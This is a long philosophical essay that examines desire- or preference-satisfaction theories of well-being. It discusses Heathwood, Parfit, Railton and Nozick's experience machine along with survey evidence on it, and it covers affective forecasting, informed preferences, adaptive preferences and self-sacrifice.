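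The sum depends on how strong Ana's wishes are, but a ranking shows only that she puts the friend above cheerfulness. One way to measure the difference is to offer her a gamble. If she cannot decide between being cheerful for certain and an 80% chance of a loyal friend, her wish for cheerfulness is 80% as strong as her wish for the friend, which fits the figures of 4 and 5. Her choices between gambles cannot show whether she wants a friend more than her neighbour does, so adding up the well-being of several people is harder than adding up Ana's.

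### Which desires count

Suppose a woman wants it to snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel her trip. Heathwood uses this case to show that getting something you want merely as a means may do you no good, so most theorists count only what people want for its own sake. This also prevents double counting. If Ana wants a quiet room only so that she can write a book, getting the room doesn't count as a benefit separate from writing the book.

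Counting only what people want for its own sake has an awkward result. A father may want his son to get top marks only because they will help the boy later, yet the day the marks arrive seems to be a good day for the father. Perhaps he has come to want the marks for themselves, or perhaps his pleasure in them is what benefits him.

Desires that a person no longer has pose a harder problem. In Heathwood's example, Ellie decides as a teenager that she wants live rock and roll at her fiftieth birthday party, and she keeps wanting it for decades. A month before the party, she realises that she can no longer stand rock and roll and wants easy listening instead. If the old desire had a strength of 2 and lasted 35 years, it contributes 70 to the sum. A new desire five times as strong that has lasted a month contributes less than 1. By this formula, the rock band is better for Ellie, even though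 she would be miserable at the party.

Derek Parfit suggested that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, I may want to swim tonight only if I still want to when tonight comes. If Ellie's old desire for the rock band was like that, we can ignore it. Heathwood replies that a dogmatic teenage Ellie might want the band whatever her older self thinks of it, and that booking it would still do the older Ellie no good.

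The English philosopher R. M. Hare's simpler rule was to count only what people want at a given time for that same time. But this may exclude too much. Someone who is terrified of skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but would regret for years not jumping, might be better off if he made himself do it. If so, later wishes about the past count even though earlier wishes about the future do not. Heathwood suggests this is because people can be aware that a wish about the present or the past has come true, but cannot yet experience the fulfilment of a wish about the future.

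Many theorists also restrict the theory to informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. On this version, Audie's wish to drink from the contaminated stream does not count in favour of drinking.

### Preferences about a whole life

Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life. You would move to a city that does not appeal to you, befriend people you have no wish to know, take up a career that bores you, and never see your family or present friends again. You would also get a drug that gradually makes you want all of this and stops you missing your old life. Your present life has its disappointments, and the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would have in it. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, you would be better off accepting. Heathwood suspects that very few people who are reasonably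 content and attached to their friends would even consider it.

One response is to stop adding up fulfilled desires and ask which whole life the person would most like to lead. Philosophers call this a global theory, as opposed to a summative one. The two can rank lives differently, because a person may prefer a life with less fulfilment of desires. You would prefer to keep your present life, so on a global theory it is the better one for you. But preferences about whole lives can change too. Once the drug had worked, you would be glad you took it, and it is not obvious why today's preference should decide which life is better. Heathwood points out that someone with changeable moods might prefer one life on Monday and another on Tuesday, even if he knew all the facts and none of them had changed.

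Global theories closely resemble life-satisfaction theories, on which a person's well-being consists in their judgement of how their life is going overall. Many social scientists favour the life-satisfaction view, and the philosopher L. W. Sumner is one of its main defenders. Michael Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the two kinds of theory are the same, because you can only judge how your life is going overall by comparing it with how you want it to go overall.

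The philosopher Daniel Haybron thinks they differ. Roughly, he says, satisfying a desire means getting what you want, while being satisfied with your life means thinking that you are getting it. In life A, Ana would probably be very satisfied. Plant replies that each view has some versions that depend on what you actually get and others that depend on what you think you get. Sumner, for instance, does not count a person as doing well if she is satisfied only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful. Heathwood's version of the desire theory counts the desires that people believe have come true, so Ana's life A scores 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, because she thinks she has everything she wants, while life B still scores 4. Heathwood therefore agrees with the hedonist about Ana. He accepts this because he thinks that being pleased about something largely consists in wanting it and believing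 that you have it, and he argues that the best desire theory and the best form of hedonism are equivalent.

Plant rejects life-satisfaction theories for a different reason. If your own judgement settles how well your life is going, you can make it go perfectly just by judging that it is perfect. He says he has decided to do this himself, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. Sumner's condition would not rule this out, because a well-informed person could still choose any reason for being satisfied, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

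This is a good objection to life-satisfaction theories, but it is weaker against global preference theories, which gives us a reason to think the two kinds of theory differ after all. Ana may be able to talk herself into judging her life generously, but she would find it much harder to stop wanting a loyal friend just by deciding to.

Both views have trouble with animals and infants. A dog presumably has no opinions or preferences about its life as a whole. If well-being depends on such attitudes, burning a dog does not make it worse off, which is absurd. The summative theory avoids this result because the dog wants the burning to stop.

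### Arguments for the theory

The American philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for a person must be connected with what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. He thought any other view of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated". An objective-list theorist counts the visits of Marta's loyal friend as good for her even though they do not matter much to her. But if she would feel nothing about them however well she understood friendship, it is hard to see what good they do her. A preference theorist can easily explain this by saying that she does not want them.

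Railton's principle requires only some connection, however, and other theories can supply one without treating every desire as a source of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hybrid views of this kind. Someone could hold, for example, that friendship is good for people as long as they want or enjoy it, but that collecting bottle tops is not good for anyone, however much they want to do it.

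The economist John Harsanyi defended the theory by appealing to respect for people's own judgement. He wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", a principle he called preference autonomy. The principle is attractive partly because the alternative seems to be that somebody else decides what is good for you. But it conflates who is the best judge of a person's good with what that good consists in. The person wearing a pair of shoes is the best judge of whether they pinch, but her judgement doesn't make them pinch. Similarly, people could be the best judges of their own good, and others could owe it to them to respect their decisions, even if their good did not consist in getting what they want.

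Economists also had a practical reason to focus on what people want. Much like Bentham, A. C. Pigou, who helped found welfare economics, thought in 1920 that well-being consists of states of consciousness. Nobody can observe and add up other people's pleasure directly, so he proposed to measure it through money. What people will pay for a thing shows roughly how much they want it, which in turn shows roughly how much satisfaction they expect from it. A town choosing between a park and a swimming pool, for example, can ask residents how much they would pay for each.

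Later economists stopped treating a fulfilled preference as a sign of well-being and began to treat it as well-being itself, so they no longer had a hidden quantity to estimate. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had taken a similar approach to the theory of rational choice, defining "goods" as whatever a person ultimately wants. More philosophers adopted preference theories from the 1960s, and by the end of the century these were probably the leading view of well-being.

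This history explains the theory's popularity better than it justifies the theory, because something can be easy to observe without being what matters. The price people will pay for something also depends on how much money they have. A rich man may pay more for a whim than a poor man can pay for a winter coat, but that doesn't mean the rich man wants his whim more.

### Whether people want things because they are good

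Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion remains a serious difficulty for the theory. A novelist wants to write a great novel because she thinks it would be a fine thing to do. It would be odd for her to think it fine because it would fulfil one of her desires. In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza took the opposite view, that we call a thing good because we desire it.

A preference theorist can agree that the novelist has reasons. Suppose Ana wants to write a book because it would be original and funny. Those features might make it a good book, but by themselves they do not make it good for Ana, since the same book could appear without benefiting a cousin who has no interest in literature. The relevant difference seems to be that Ana cares about it. On this reply, people want a thing because of its qualities, and it is good for them because they want it.

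The reply works less well when people want something because they expect it to be good for *them*. A man deciding whether to have children may ask if he would be better off with them. Telling him that they will be good for him if he wants them doesn't help, because he is trying to decide what to want. The theorist could tell him to choose whichever life would fulfil more of the desires he would have in it, but the same advice favoured the billionaire's drug.

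In *The Desirability of the Good*, Massimo Reichlin (2025) accepts that a nearly universal desire for something is evidence that it is good, but denies that the desire is what makes it good. He treats such desire as one of five signs of an objective good: most people want it; most of those who get it are glad of it, including those who had not wanted it; the satisfaction lasts; people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it; and they miss it badly if they lose it. Health meets these conditions, although healthy people seldom think about it, but revenge does not, because the satisfaction soon fades.

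Reichlin's best example is a shy person who never wanted friends, is persuaded to make some, and finds that life has improved. Reichlin would say that friendship was good for this person all along, while a preference theorist would say that it became good when the person began to want it. Both accounts agree that life with friends is good for this person, but they disagree about whether the person was missing something before. I think most people would say yes. A preference theorist who wants to agree has to appeal to what the shy person would have wanted if they had known what friendship was like.

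### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feeling good is not enough comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You might believe you were finishing a great novel or getting to know a new friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes stimulating your brain. In his 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you did. Friendly aliens run the machines, and everybody else can use one too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

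If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, you should plug into the experience machine. A preference theorist can explain why you should not. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, not just to have the experience of writing it, so the machine would leave that desire unsatisfied without the person knowing. Ana's life A is similar, except that other people deceive her. But some people would be delighted to plug in. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the theory implies that these people would be better off inside, which most people who refuse the machine would find hard to accept.

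For decades philosophers relied on their own and their students' reactions to the experience machine, but more recently several researchers have run surveys. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) tests Nozick's own story and a variant about a stranger called Boris. Richard Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) alters the Boris story so that both of his possible lives are equally happy. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without cutting them off from the world.

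| Survey | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine or not | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine or not | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill or not | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris: a far more enjoyable life in the machine, or a real one | 55% |
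| Rowland | For Boris: equally happy lives in the machine or in reality | 10% |

Nozick was right that most people refuse his offer, but their reasons are less clear. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others thought of their families. Guido Löhr (2018) asked both professional philosophers and ordinary people about the machine, and one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside, since the question is what would be best for the person who plugs in. Löhr found similar lapses among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the ordinary people who did. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story, so experts' reactions are not much more reliable than anyone else's.

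The main dispute is over status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that people who refuse to enter the machine might equally refuse to leave it, and De Brigard's results partly confirm this. Writers often cite his finding that only 13% would return to reality, but in that version reality was a prison. When it was a life of luxury in Monaco, half chose to return. That is still far below the large majority who refuse to enter the machine, so people do seem to prefer whatever life they think they have. However, he had only about 24 students in each group, and his design reverses the bias instead of removing it, because the machine is now the status quo. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals largely to status quo bias and dislike of risk, and notes that some users of the virtual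 world Second Life find fulfilment there.

But preferring one's present life is not always a mistake. Basil Smith has argued that people reasonably want to keep the particular friends and places they already have. On a preference theory, this wish counts like any other. Someone who refuses to leave the machine because she believes her friends are in it cares about something other than pleasure, although she may be wrong that they are there.

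Weijers tried to avoid the bias by asking about Boris, who has already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it without knowing it. Nearly all his best times were in the machine. When Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris himself, a slight majority chose the machine. Weijers concluded that these answers neither refute nor support theories on which only experiences matter.

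Rowland points out that people can think contact with reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine, if they think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. When the two lives were equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people recommended the real one. They did not have the option of answering that it made no difference, but Rowland asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made none. Most said, in effect, that reality matters in itself.

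The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this story, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it, as one would accept a free lottery ticket. This criticism is fair, because Rowland's result shows that few people are confident that reality doesn't matter, but it can't show how much they think it matters. Together, the two Boris surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight and about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life.

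The pill results support this interpretation. People were almost twice as willing to take the pill as to enter the machine, so most of them do not seem to object to artificial pleasure itself. Someone who takes the pill still has real friends and a real job. Nearly half still refused it, perhaps because they do not want to feel wonderful on sad occasions, such as a funeral. In 2021 K. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure and no other experience. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future that we should try to bring about. The students may have been judging the state of the world rather than the well-being of anyone in it.

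Nearly all the respondents were students or people who take online surveys, and none of them had to live with their answer. The surveys are still fairly good evidence against the claim that pleasure is all anyone wants, but weaker evidence about what is good for people. A hedonist can accept that people want reality and maintain that getting it does them no good unless they enjoy it, just as people's preference for their own lottery numbers does not make those numbers more likely to win. On a preference theory, however, if Boris wants a real life for its own sake, having one is good for him.

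### Why the theories usually agree

Hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists usually agree about everyday cases. Suppose a dentist cures Ana's toothache. A hedonist thinks she is better off because she feels better, a preference theorist because she wanted the pain to stop, and an objective-list theorist because she is healthier, if health is on the list. Nearly everyone wants to feel good, as Ana does, so the hedonist and the preference theorist will agree about most people in most situations.

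The same is true of many items on objective lists. Heathwood observes that almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so a preference theorist can explain why they look like goods for everybody. Friendship and knowledge also tend to make people happy. If Ana spends more time with a loyal friend, all three theorists will normally agree that this is good for her. They will disagree only about whether it is good because she enjoys it, because she wanted it, or because friendship is good in itself.

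This overlap is useful to researchers, who have to measure well-being before philosophers agree on what it is. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, Plant notes, takes half a minute or less. Having them divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each is more detailed but takes about 40 minutes. Plant is sympathetic to hedonism and would ideally measure feelings, but he accepts that the quick question gives useful information about well-being whichever theory is true.

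The agreement depends on people wanting to feel good, and it weakens as that desire does. If Ana cared only about the friend and the book, life A would score −8 and life B +8. Her good spirits in life A would add nothing, though a hedonist would still count them. The same would be true of someone who had lost the wish to be cheerful because of depression.

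## When getting what you want does not make you better off

Getting what you want can leave you no better off, or even worse off. A man eats the pie he was craving and has an allergic reaction. A woman gets the job she has wanted for years and soon finds it dull. Preference theorists usually respond that only some wants count towards well-being, but each way of deciding which ones count has problems.

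### Wrong guesses about feelings

People choose jobs, homes and partners partly by guessing how they will feel later, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In a 2008 paper, Paul Eastwick and his colleagues followed students in relationships for nine months and repeatedly asked how upset they would be if the relationship ended. The relationships of 26 students did end, and the researchers compared each student's forecast from two weeks before the break-up with how the student felt at four points over the next three months. On average the students were less upset than they had expected, and those most in love had overestimated the most. They predicted fairly well how quickly they would recover, but they overestimated how upset they would be at first.

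Guesses about money can be wrong in the same way. In 2006 Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues compared how much of the day American women spent in a bad mood with what other people guessed. People guessed 58% for women with household incomes below $20,000 and 26% for those above $100,000. The real figures were 32% and 20%. These were guesses about other people, but someone deciding whether to chase a higher salary presumably makes similar guesses about their own life.

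*Using emotion to guide decisions*, a psychology paper, gives two common explanations for why people wrongly predict how events will make them feel. People picture the main part of an event and forget the rest, so someone planning a beach holiday imagines the sunset but not the sunburn. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the error in people's forecasts of their feelings comes from how researchers word the questions. A researcher might ask how happy you will feel if your candidate wins an election, and afterwards ask how happy you feel in general. If you took the first question to be about the election, your two answers measure different things. When Levine and colleagues asked both times about feelings towards the event itself, people's forecasts were accurate. Timothy Wilson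 and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had left out many studies that contradicted their claim and miscoded some of the others.

According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, some studies find that people overestimate their future feelings, some that they underestimate them, and some that they forecast them accurately. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that many of the tests concern particular and often rare events, such as elections. People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, and their mistakes are mostly about how much and for how long. These mistakes can still matter a lot when someone has to choose between two good things.

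Bad forecasts are a weaker objection to the preference theory than they may seem. Suppose a clerk accepts a two-hour commute because she overestimates the pleasure a bigger salary will bring. If she wants the salary only as a means to pleasure, most theorists do not count satisfying that want toward her well-being. She wants to feel good for its own sake, and she doesn't, so the theory correctly implies that the salary has not made her better off.

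A want for something for its own sake is harder to explain when it rests on ignorance. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He treats this case as he did Audie and the contaminated stream, by counting the many later wants that the illness would frustrate.

This doesn't help when a fulfilled want does no harm and merely disappoints. Philosophers call these cases Dead Sea apples, after a legendary fruit that turned to ash when picked. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that some wants have two parts. A woman who longs to see Venice may want both to see it and to love it. If she sees it but doesn't love it, she has got only half of what she wanted.

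### What you would want if you knew better

Many philosophers count only informed preferences. Richard Brandt counted the wants that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Harsanyi held that people's own preferences are the ultimate test of their good, but he meant their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

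Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the definition grew more demanding. On one version, something is good for me if I would want it after learning all about it and its effects, which rules out the pie. But facts alone may not tell me which of two films I would rather see, because I also need to know what watching each one would be like for me. Theorists therefore added that the informed person must have experienced every life open to them, understood what they learned, and reasoned well.

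A perfectly informed version of me would be a very different person. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that a perfectly informed Griffin might love caviar, but that giving caviar to the real one, who had never acquired the taste, would not benefit him. Railton therefore turned the informed person into an adviser. He defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. An informed Griffin, knowing that the real one dislikes caviar, would presumably recommend something else.

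This definition does not require the adviser to be kind, so the adviser might find the real person's ignorance pathetic and wish them ill. A theorist could add that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then the definition would be circular, because it would use the idea it is supposed to explain. Shemmer gives a different example of advice that does not seem binding. Suppose my informed self converts to a religion, which the information allows but does not require. He now wants me to convert too, but it could still be unreasonable for me to do so.

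Connie Rosati argues that people may not care what their adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, uses the example of someone who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how this feels to the friends, her adviser needs empathy that she lacks. The adviser may want her to stop, but that need not move her, just as a man who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it. This is a difficulty for Railton, who held that a person's good has to appeal to them in some way.

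Rosati and David Sobel also doubt that there could be such an adviser. One person can compare two flavours of ice cream because tasting the first hardly changes the taster. But the adviser can know a life of sympathetic attention to other people, or one of cheerful insensitivity, from the inside only by becoming that sort of person, and nobody can be both at once. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concludes that the informed-preference approach is unworkable.

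*Against utilitarianism*, an essay on the website LessWrong, outlines Sobel's argument. If the adviser lived all the lives one after another and remembered them, she could never find out what it is like to be a villager who has not imagined living anywhere else, because she would arrive in the village remembering several cities. If she instead forgot each life before beginning the next, the villager might prefer the village and the city-dweller the city, and the adviser would need a further standard to choose between their verdicts.

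The essay replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, which is more than we ask of any other judge. Norlin suggests requiring only that people know as much as they are capable of knowing. A theorist can also accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking. These replies save a modest version of the theory, from which we can conclude that the pie is bad for the man with the allergy, but perhaps not whether he would be better off as a monk or a soldier.

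The philosopher David Enoch asks why a preference theorist should care about better information. People replace a watch's flat battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong, and nobody would need to replace the battery. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for me, it is hard to see what is wrong with wanting it in ignorance. A theorist who corrects people's wants seems to treat them as evidence of what was already good for them. She could answer that people themselves want to know the facts before they choose. This is true of the man with the pie, but perhaps not of someone who would rather not know.

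### The stranger's cure

Some wants are well informed but have little to do with the life of the person who has them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy for the stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If every fulfilled want makes a life better, the cure made Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible.

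Parfit's revised account, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only wants about one's own life. Suppose a father is in exile and can never have news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, on this view it is not bad for him, however much he wanted the child to live. But if he tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he cared about in his own life. He is then worse off, even though he will never know. Parfit thinks this is so even if the children's troubles begin after the father dies, because his death only ensures that he never finds out.

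It can be hard to say which wants are about one's own life. The exile might claim that he wants to be a person whose children do well. Parfit replies that this doesn't make their fortunes part of his life. In the same way, if a man cuts his cheek shaving today, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later did so, but this doesn't change Confucius.

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a more exact test, under which a want counts only if it could not be fulfilled at a time when the person did not exist. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. A football team could win even if a particular supporter did not exist, yet the victory may be what she hopes for most, and it seems to be good for her. He would count wants of any kind, provided the person is aware that they have been fulfilled, but this implies that a secret affair does not harm a wife who never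 suspects it.

| Event | If all wants count | If only wants about one's own life count | If the person must be aware of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and Parfit never hears | Better for Parfit | No effect | No effect |
| The team wins and the supporter is watching | Better for her | No effect | Better for her |
| The husband has an affair and his wife never knows | Worse for her | Worse for her | No effect |

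Most people would probably say that the cure has no effect, the victory is good for the supporter, and the affair is bad for the wife. None of the three rules gives all of those answers. One could count wants about one's own life in every case and other wants only when the person learns the outcome, but it isn't obvious why well-being should work this way.

### The addict

In another of Parfit's examples, he offers to make your life go better by getting you addicted to a drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, and you will always have one available. The desire, the injection and its effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life stays the same.

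If each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and each fulfilled craving counts once, forty years of daily injections add 10 × 365 × 40 = 146,000 to the sum. If you also regret the addiction every day with a strength of 3, that subtracts 3 × 365 × 40 = 43,800. The simple theory therefore implies that Parfit has made you much better off, with a net gain of 102,200, but hardly anyone would accept his offer.

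Weighting each want by how long it lasts can reverse the result. If the craving lasts half an hour and the regret lasts sixteen waking hours, then each day the craving adds 5 and the regret subtracts 48. But this depends on how long the regret lasts, and you might regret the addiction only for a moment when you pack your supplies for a trip.

One could ignore desires that people would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because someone in agony desperately wants the pain to stop, but would rather not have that desire. If the desire didn't count, agony could not be bad for them. The rule would also exclude every desire of people who never think about their own desires.

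Parfit's solution is the global theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the morning cravings into account when you formed that preference, so they do not count again. Parfit also imagines a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied daily wants, the endless life must eventually come out ahead, but he thinks the fifty years would be better, and he would probably prefer them.

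Critics ask why a preference about one's whole life should always override what one wants from day to day. A man might spend his life enjoying idle afternoons while wishing, on the whole, that he were more ambitious. It isn't clear that he would be better off if he became more ambitious but enjoyed none of his new life.

Heathwood still adds up satisfied wants, but counts only those that involve genuine attraction. Parfit's addict feels compelled to take the drug but does not look forward to it, like the philosopher Warren Quinn's imagined man who turns on every radio he sees without caring to hear anything. On this view, the injections add nothing to the addict's well-being. If he did look forward to the drug, and it had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks giving it to him would benefit him, much as introducing somebody to a new hobby would.

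### Wants shaped by deprivation

Poverty and discrimination can also teach people to want little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fable illustrates what he called adaptive preferences, which shift, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. If the fox sincerely stops wanting grapes, a simple preference theory implies that the fox loses nothing by going without them.

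The economist Amartya Sen thought this made preferences and reported satisfaction poor guides to how deprived people are doing. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said so, although Sen had no reason to think they were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Men there moved up to lighter, better-paid work, but women never did. Jayamma did not protest because she accepted this as the way things were.

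Counting only informed preferences does not solve this problem. Jayamma presumably knew that the men earned more, and further facts like this might not have changed what she expected for herself. Nussbaum concludes that governments should make sure people have certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and get an education, whether or not they ask for them. Her list is meant to guide politics, but it has a similar appeal to an objective-list theory, on which being overworked and underpaid can be bad for Jayamma even if she does not mind.

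Others warn that it is too easy to dismiss what deprived people say. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that someone who goes along with bad treatment may be choosing sensibly among bad options. For instance, a mother who feeds her sons before herself may want a proper meal as much as anyone, but know that they will have to support her in old age. Khader still thinks that some preferences are adaptive. On her account, if people would change a preference once they had a decent alternative and a chance to think about it, we have some reason to think that deprivation caused it.

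The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the use of adaptation to dismiss disabled people's reports that their lives go well. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for a 1999 paper, and 54% of those with serious and lasting disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Barnes argues that we can dismiss such answers as adaptation only if we already believe that disability makes people worse off, which is what their testimony was supposed to help us decide. The same reasoning would let us dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay in a society that treats them badly.

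Barnes is right that we cannot call a preference adaptive just because we would not share it. But being satisfied with one's life is different from preferring it to the alternatives. A woman who uses a wheelchair may be very satisfied with her life whether or not she wants a cure. The preferences of people who have lived both with and without a disability would be more useful to know, though those preferences may have changed over time.

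### Before and after

Suppose a keen runner loses the use of his legs. Beforehand he would have given almost anything to prevent it. Ten years later he has a new sport, new friends and a different job, and he says he would not go back. Whether the accident was bad for him seems to depend on whether we use his earlier or later preferences. Brandt thought that changes in preference like this were the fundamental difficulty for the preference theory.

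We cannot rely on the runner's present satisfaction alone. Parfit imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, where he would never regret either choice. If never regretting a choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other. He therefore compares how strong his preferences would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, the evening with the play is better for him. Similarly, we should ask how glad the runner would have been of his life if the accident had not happened. He might have been equally glad of it, in which case the two lives may be about equally good for him.

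If possible preferences count as much as existing ones, we might do just as well to replace our wants with ones that are easier to satisfy. Most people think their existing attachments deserve some priority, which is why they would refuse a billionaire's offer of a new life and a drug to make them want it. But if existing wants always had priority, a teenager's wants could determine what would be good for her at fifty.

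The philosopher Dale Dorsey has suggested that when a past want comes true, the person benefits at the time they had the want. A rock band at Ellie's party would then benefit her as the teenager who wanted it, but not as the adult who has to listen to it. This might also explain why people respect the wishes of the dead. But it implies that an event can make someone's life better decades before it happens, which is hard to believe. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that the theory has to become more complicated to deal with unstable wants, and considers versions that give stable wants more weight.

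### Giving something up for others

In 1980 Overvold argued that preference theories leave no room for self-sacrifice. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed, and not the best thing for the person who does it. But if you act voluntarily, you presumably do what you most want. If you are also well informed, a theory that identifies your good with your strongest informed preference implies that the act is best for you, and therefore not a sacrifice.

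Heathwood describes a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill you instead, and you do so because you think five lives matter more than one. You have done what you most wanted, but it was obviously not the best thing for you. A theorist who adds up fulfilled wants can explain this easily, because dying prevents you from fulfilling your later wants. A global theorist has more trouble, because you prefer the shorter life in which you save the others. But adding up wants runs into the problem of Parfit's addict, which the global theory avoids.

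Overvold's solution was to count only wants that could not be fulfilled unless the person existed, which excludes your wish for the workers to be saved. It also excludes parents' hopes for their children, although devoted parents seem to benefit when those hopes come true.

Adding up wants does not explain small sacrifices, such as letting a friend have the last slice of pizza, because they don't frustrate any of your future wants. Here Heathwood again counts only what genuinely attracts you, which was eating the slice yourself. A smoker who is trying to quit wants, all things considered, not to smoke, and he succeeds for a month. If we count what he chose, he had an excellent month, but he would call it miserable because he was still attracted to smoking.

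Heathwood accepts that giving your friend the pizza may be best for you if you would love to see them enjoy it and would feel guilty eating it yourself. This seems right, since a generous act need not leave the giver worse off. Mariqueo-Russell explains reluctant giving differently. He denies that people are always moved most by what they want most, so on his view you can want to eat the pizza more than you want to give it away, and still give it away.

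Heathwood considers an objection about a perfectly cool and rational being that plays chess to win but is attracted to nothing. It may seem better for this being to win than to lose. He replies that if it does not mind losing, winning does not benefit it, and that people who disagree are probably imagining someone like Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. His reply is persuasive if the being has never cared about anything.

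### Counting blades of grass

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined a talented man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but still prefers to count. He is well informed. The counting is part of his own life, he wants it for his life as a whole, and he finds it attractive. We can also suppose that his taste for it is stable and that he was never deprived of anything better. None of the restrictions above excludes his preference, yet many people think that he is wasting his life.

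There is no reason why full information should always put an end to such wants. Anyone who is sure that it would may be assuming that an ideally informed person stops wanting what is not worth having. That assumes that some things are worth having whether or not people want them. Sidgwick took this route. He considered defining a person's good as what they would want if they foresaw all the consequences, but settled on what they would want if their desires were in harmony with reason.

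Preference theorists can instead accept that counting grass is good for this man, while still saying that mathematics would be a more admirable use of his talent or more useful to others. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that such odd desires contribute to well-being, provided that the person can describe the activity so that others understand what attracts him to it. Lin thinks that being attracted to it is enough. People who pity the man may be imagining how bored they would be in his place, but he is not bored.

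Parfit's more offensive example is a man who most wants to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught. On the Success Theory, a life of undetected cruelty could be the best life for him. In one way this is easier to accept than the grass-counter example, because part of what outrages people about a cruel man who prospers is that he does prosper. We can condemn his life without denying that he benefits from it.

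### Wanting what is worth having

Those who still think the grass-counter is missing something may prefer a theory that combines wanting with objective value. Parfit sketches one at the end of his discussion: what is good for people might be to have knowledge, love or an awareness of beauty and to want them strongly. Hedonists argue that knowledge or love would be no good to somebody who took no pleasure in it and had no wish for it to continue, so all the value must lie in the pleasure. But this assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, whereas a lock and a key can each be useless alone and useful together.

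On a hybrid theory of this kind, the grass-counter gets what he wants, but what he wants isn't worth much. Marta, the historian who cared little about her loyal friend's visits, has something worth having but gains little from it. Ana benefits from having a loyal friend because friendship is valuable and she wants it.

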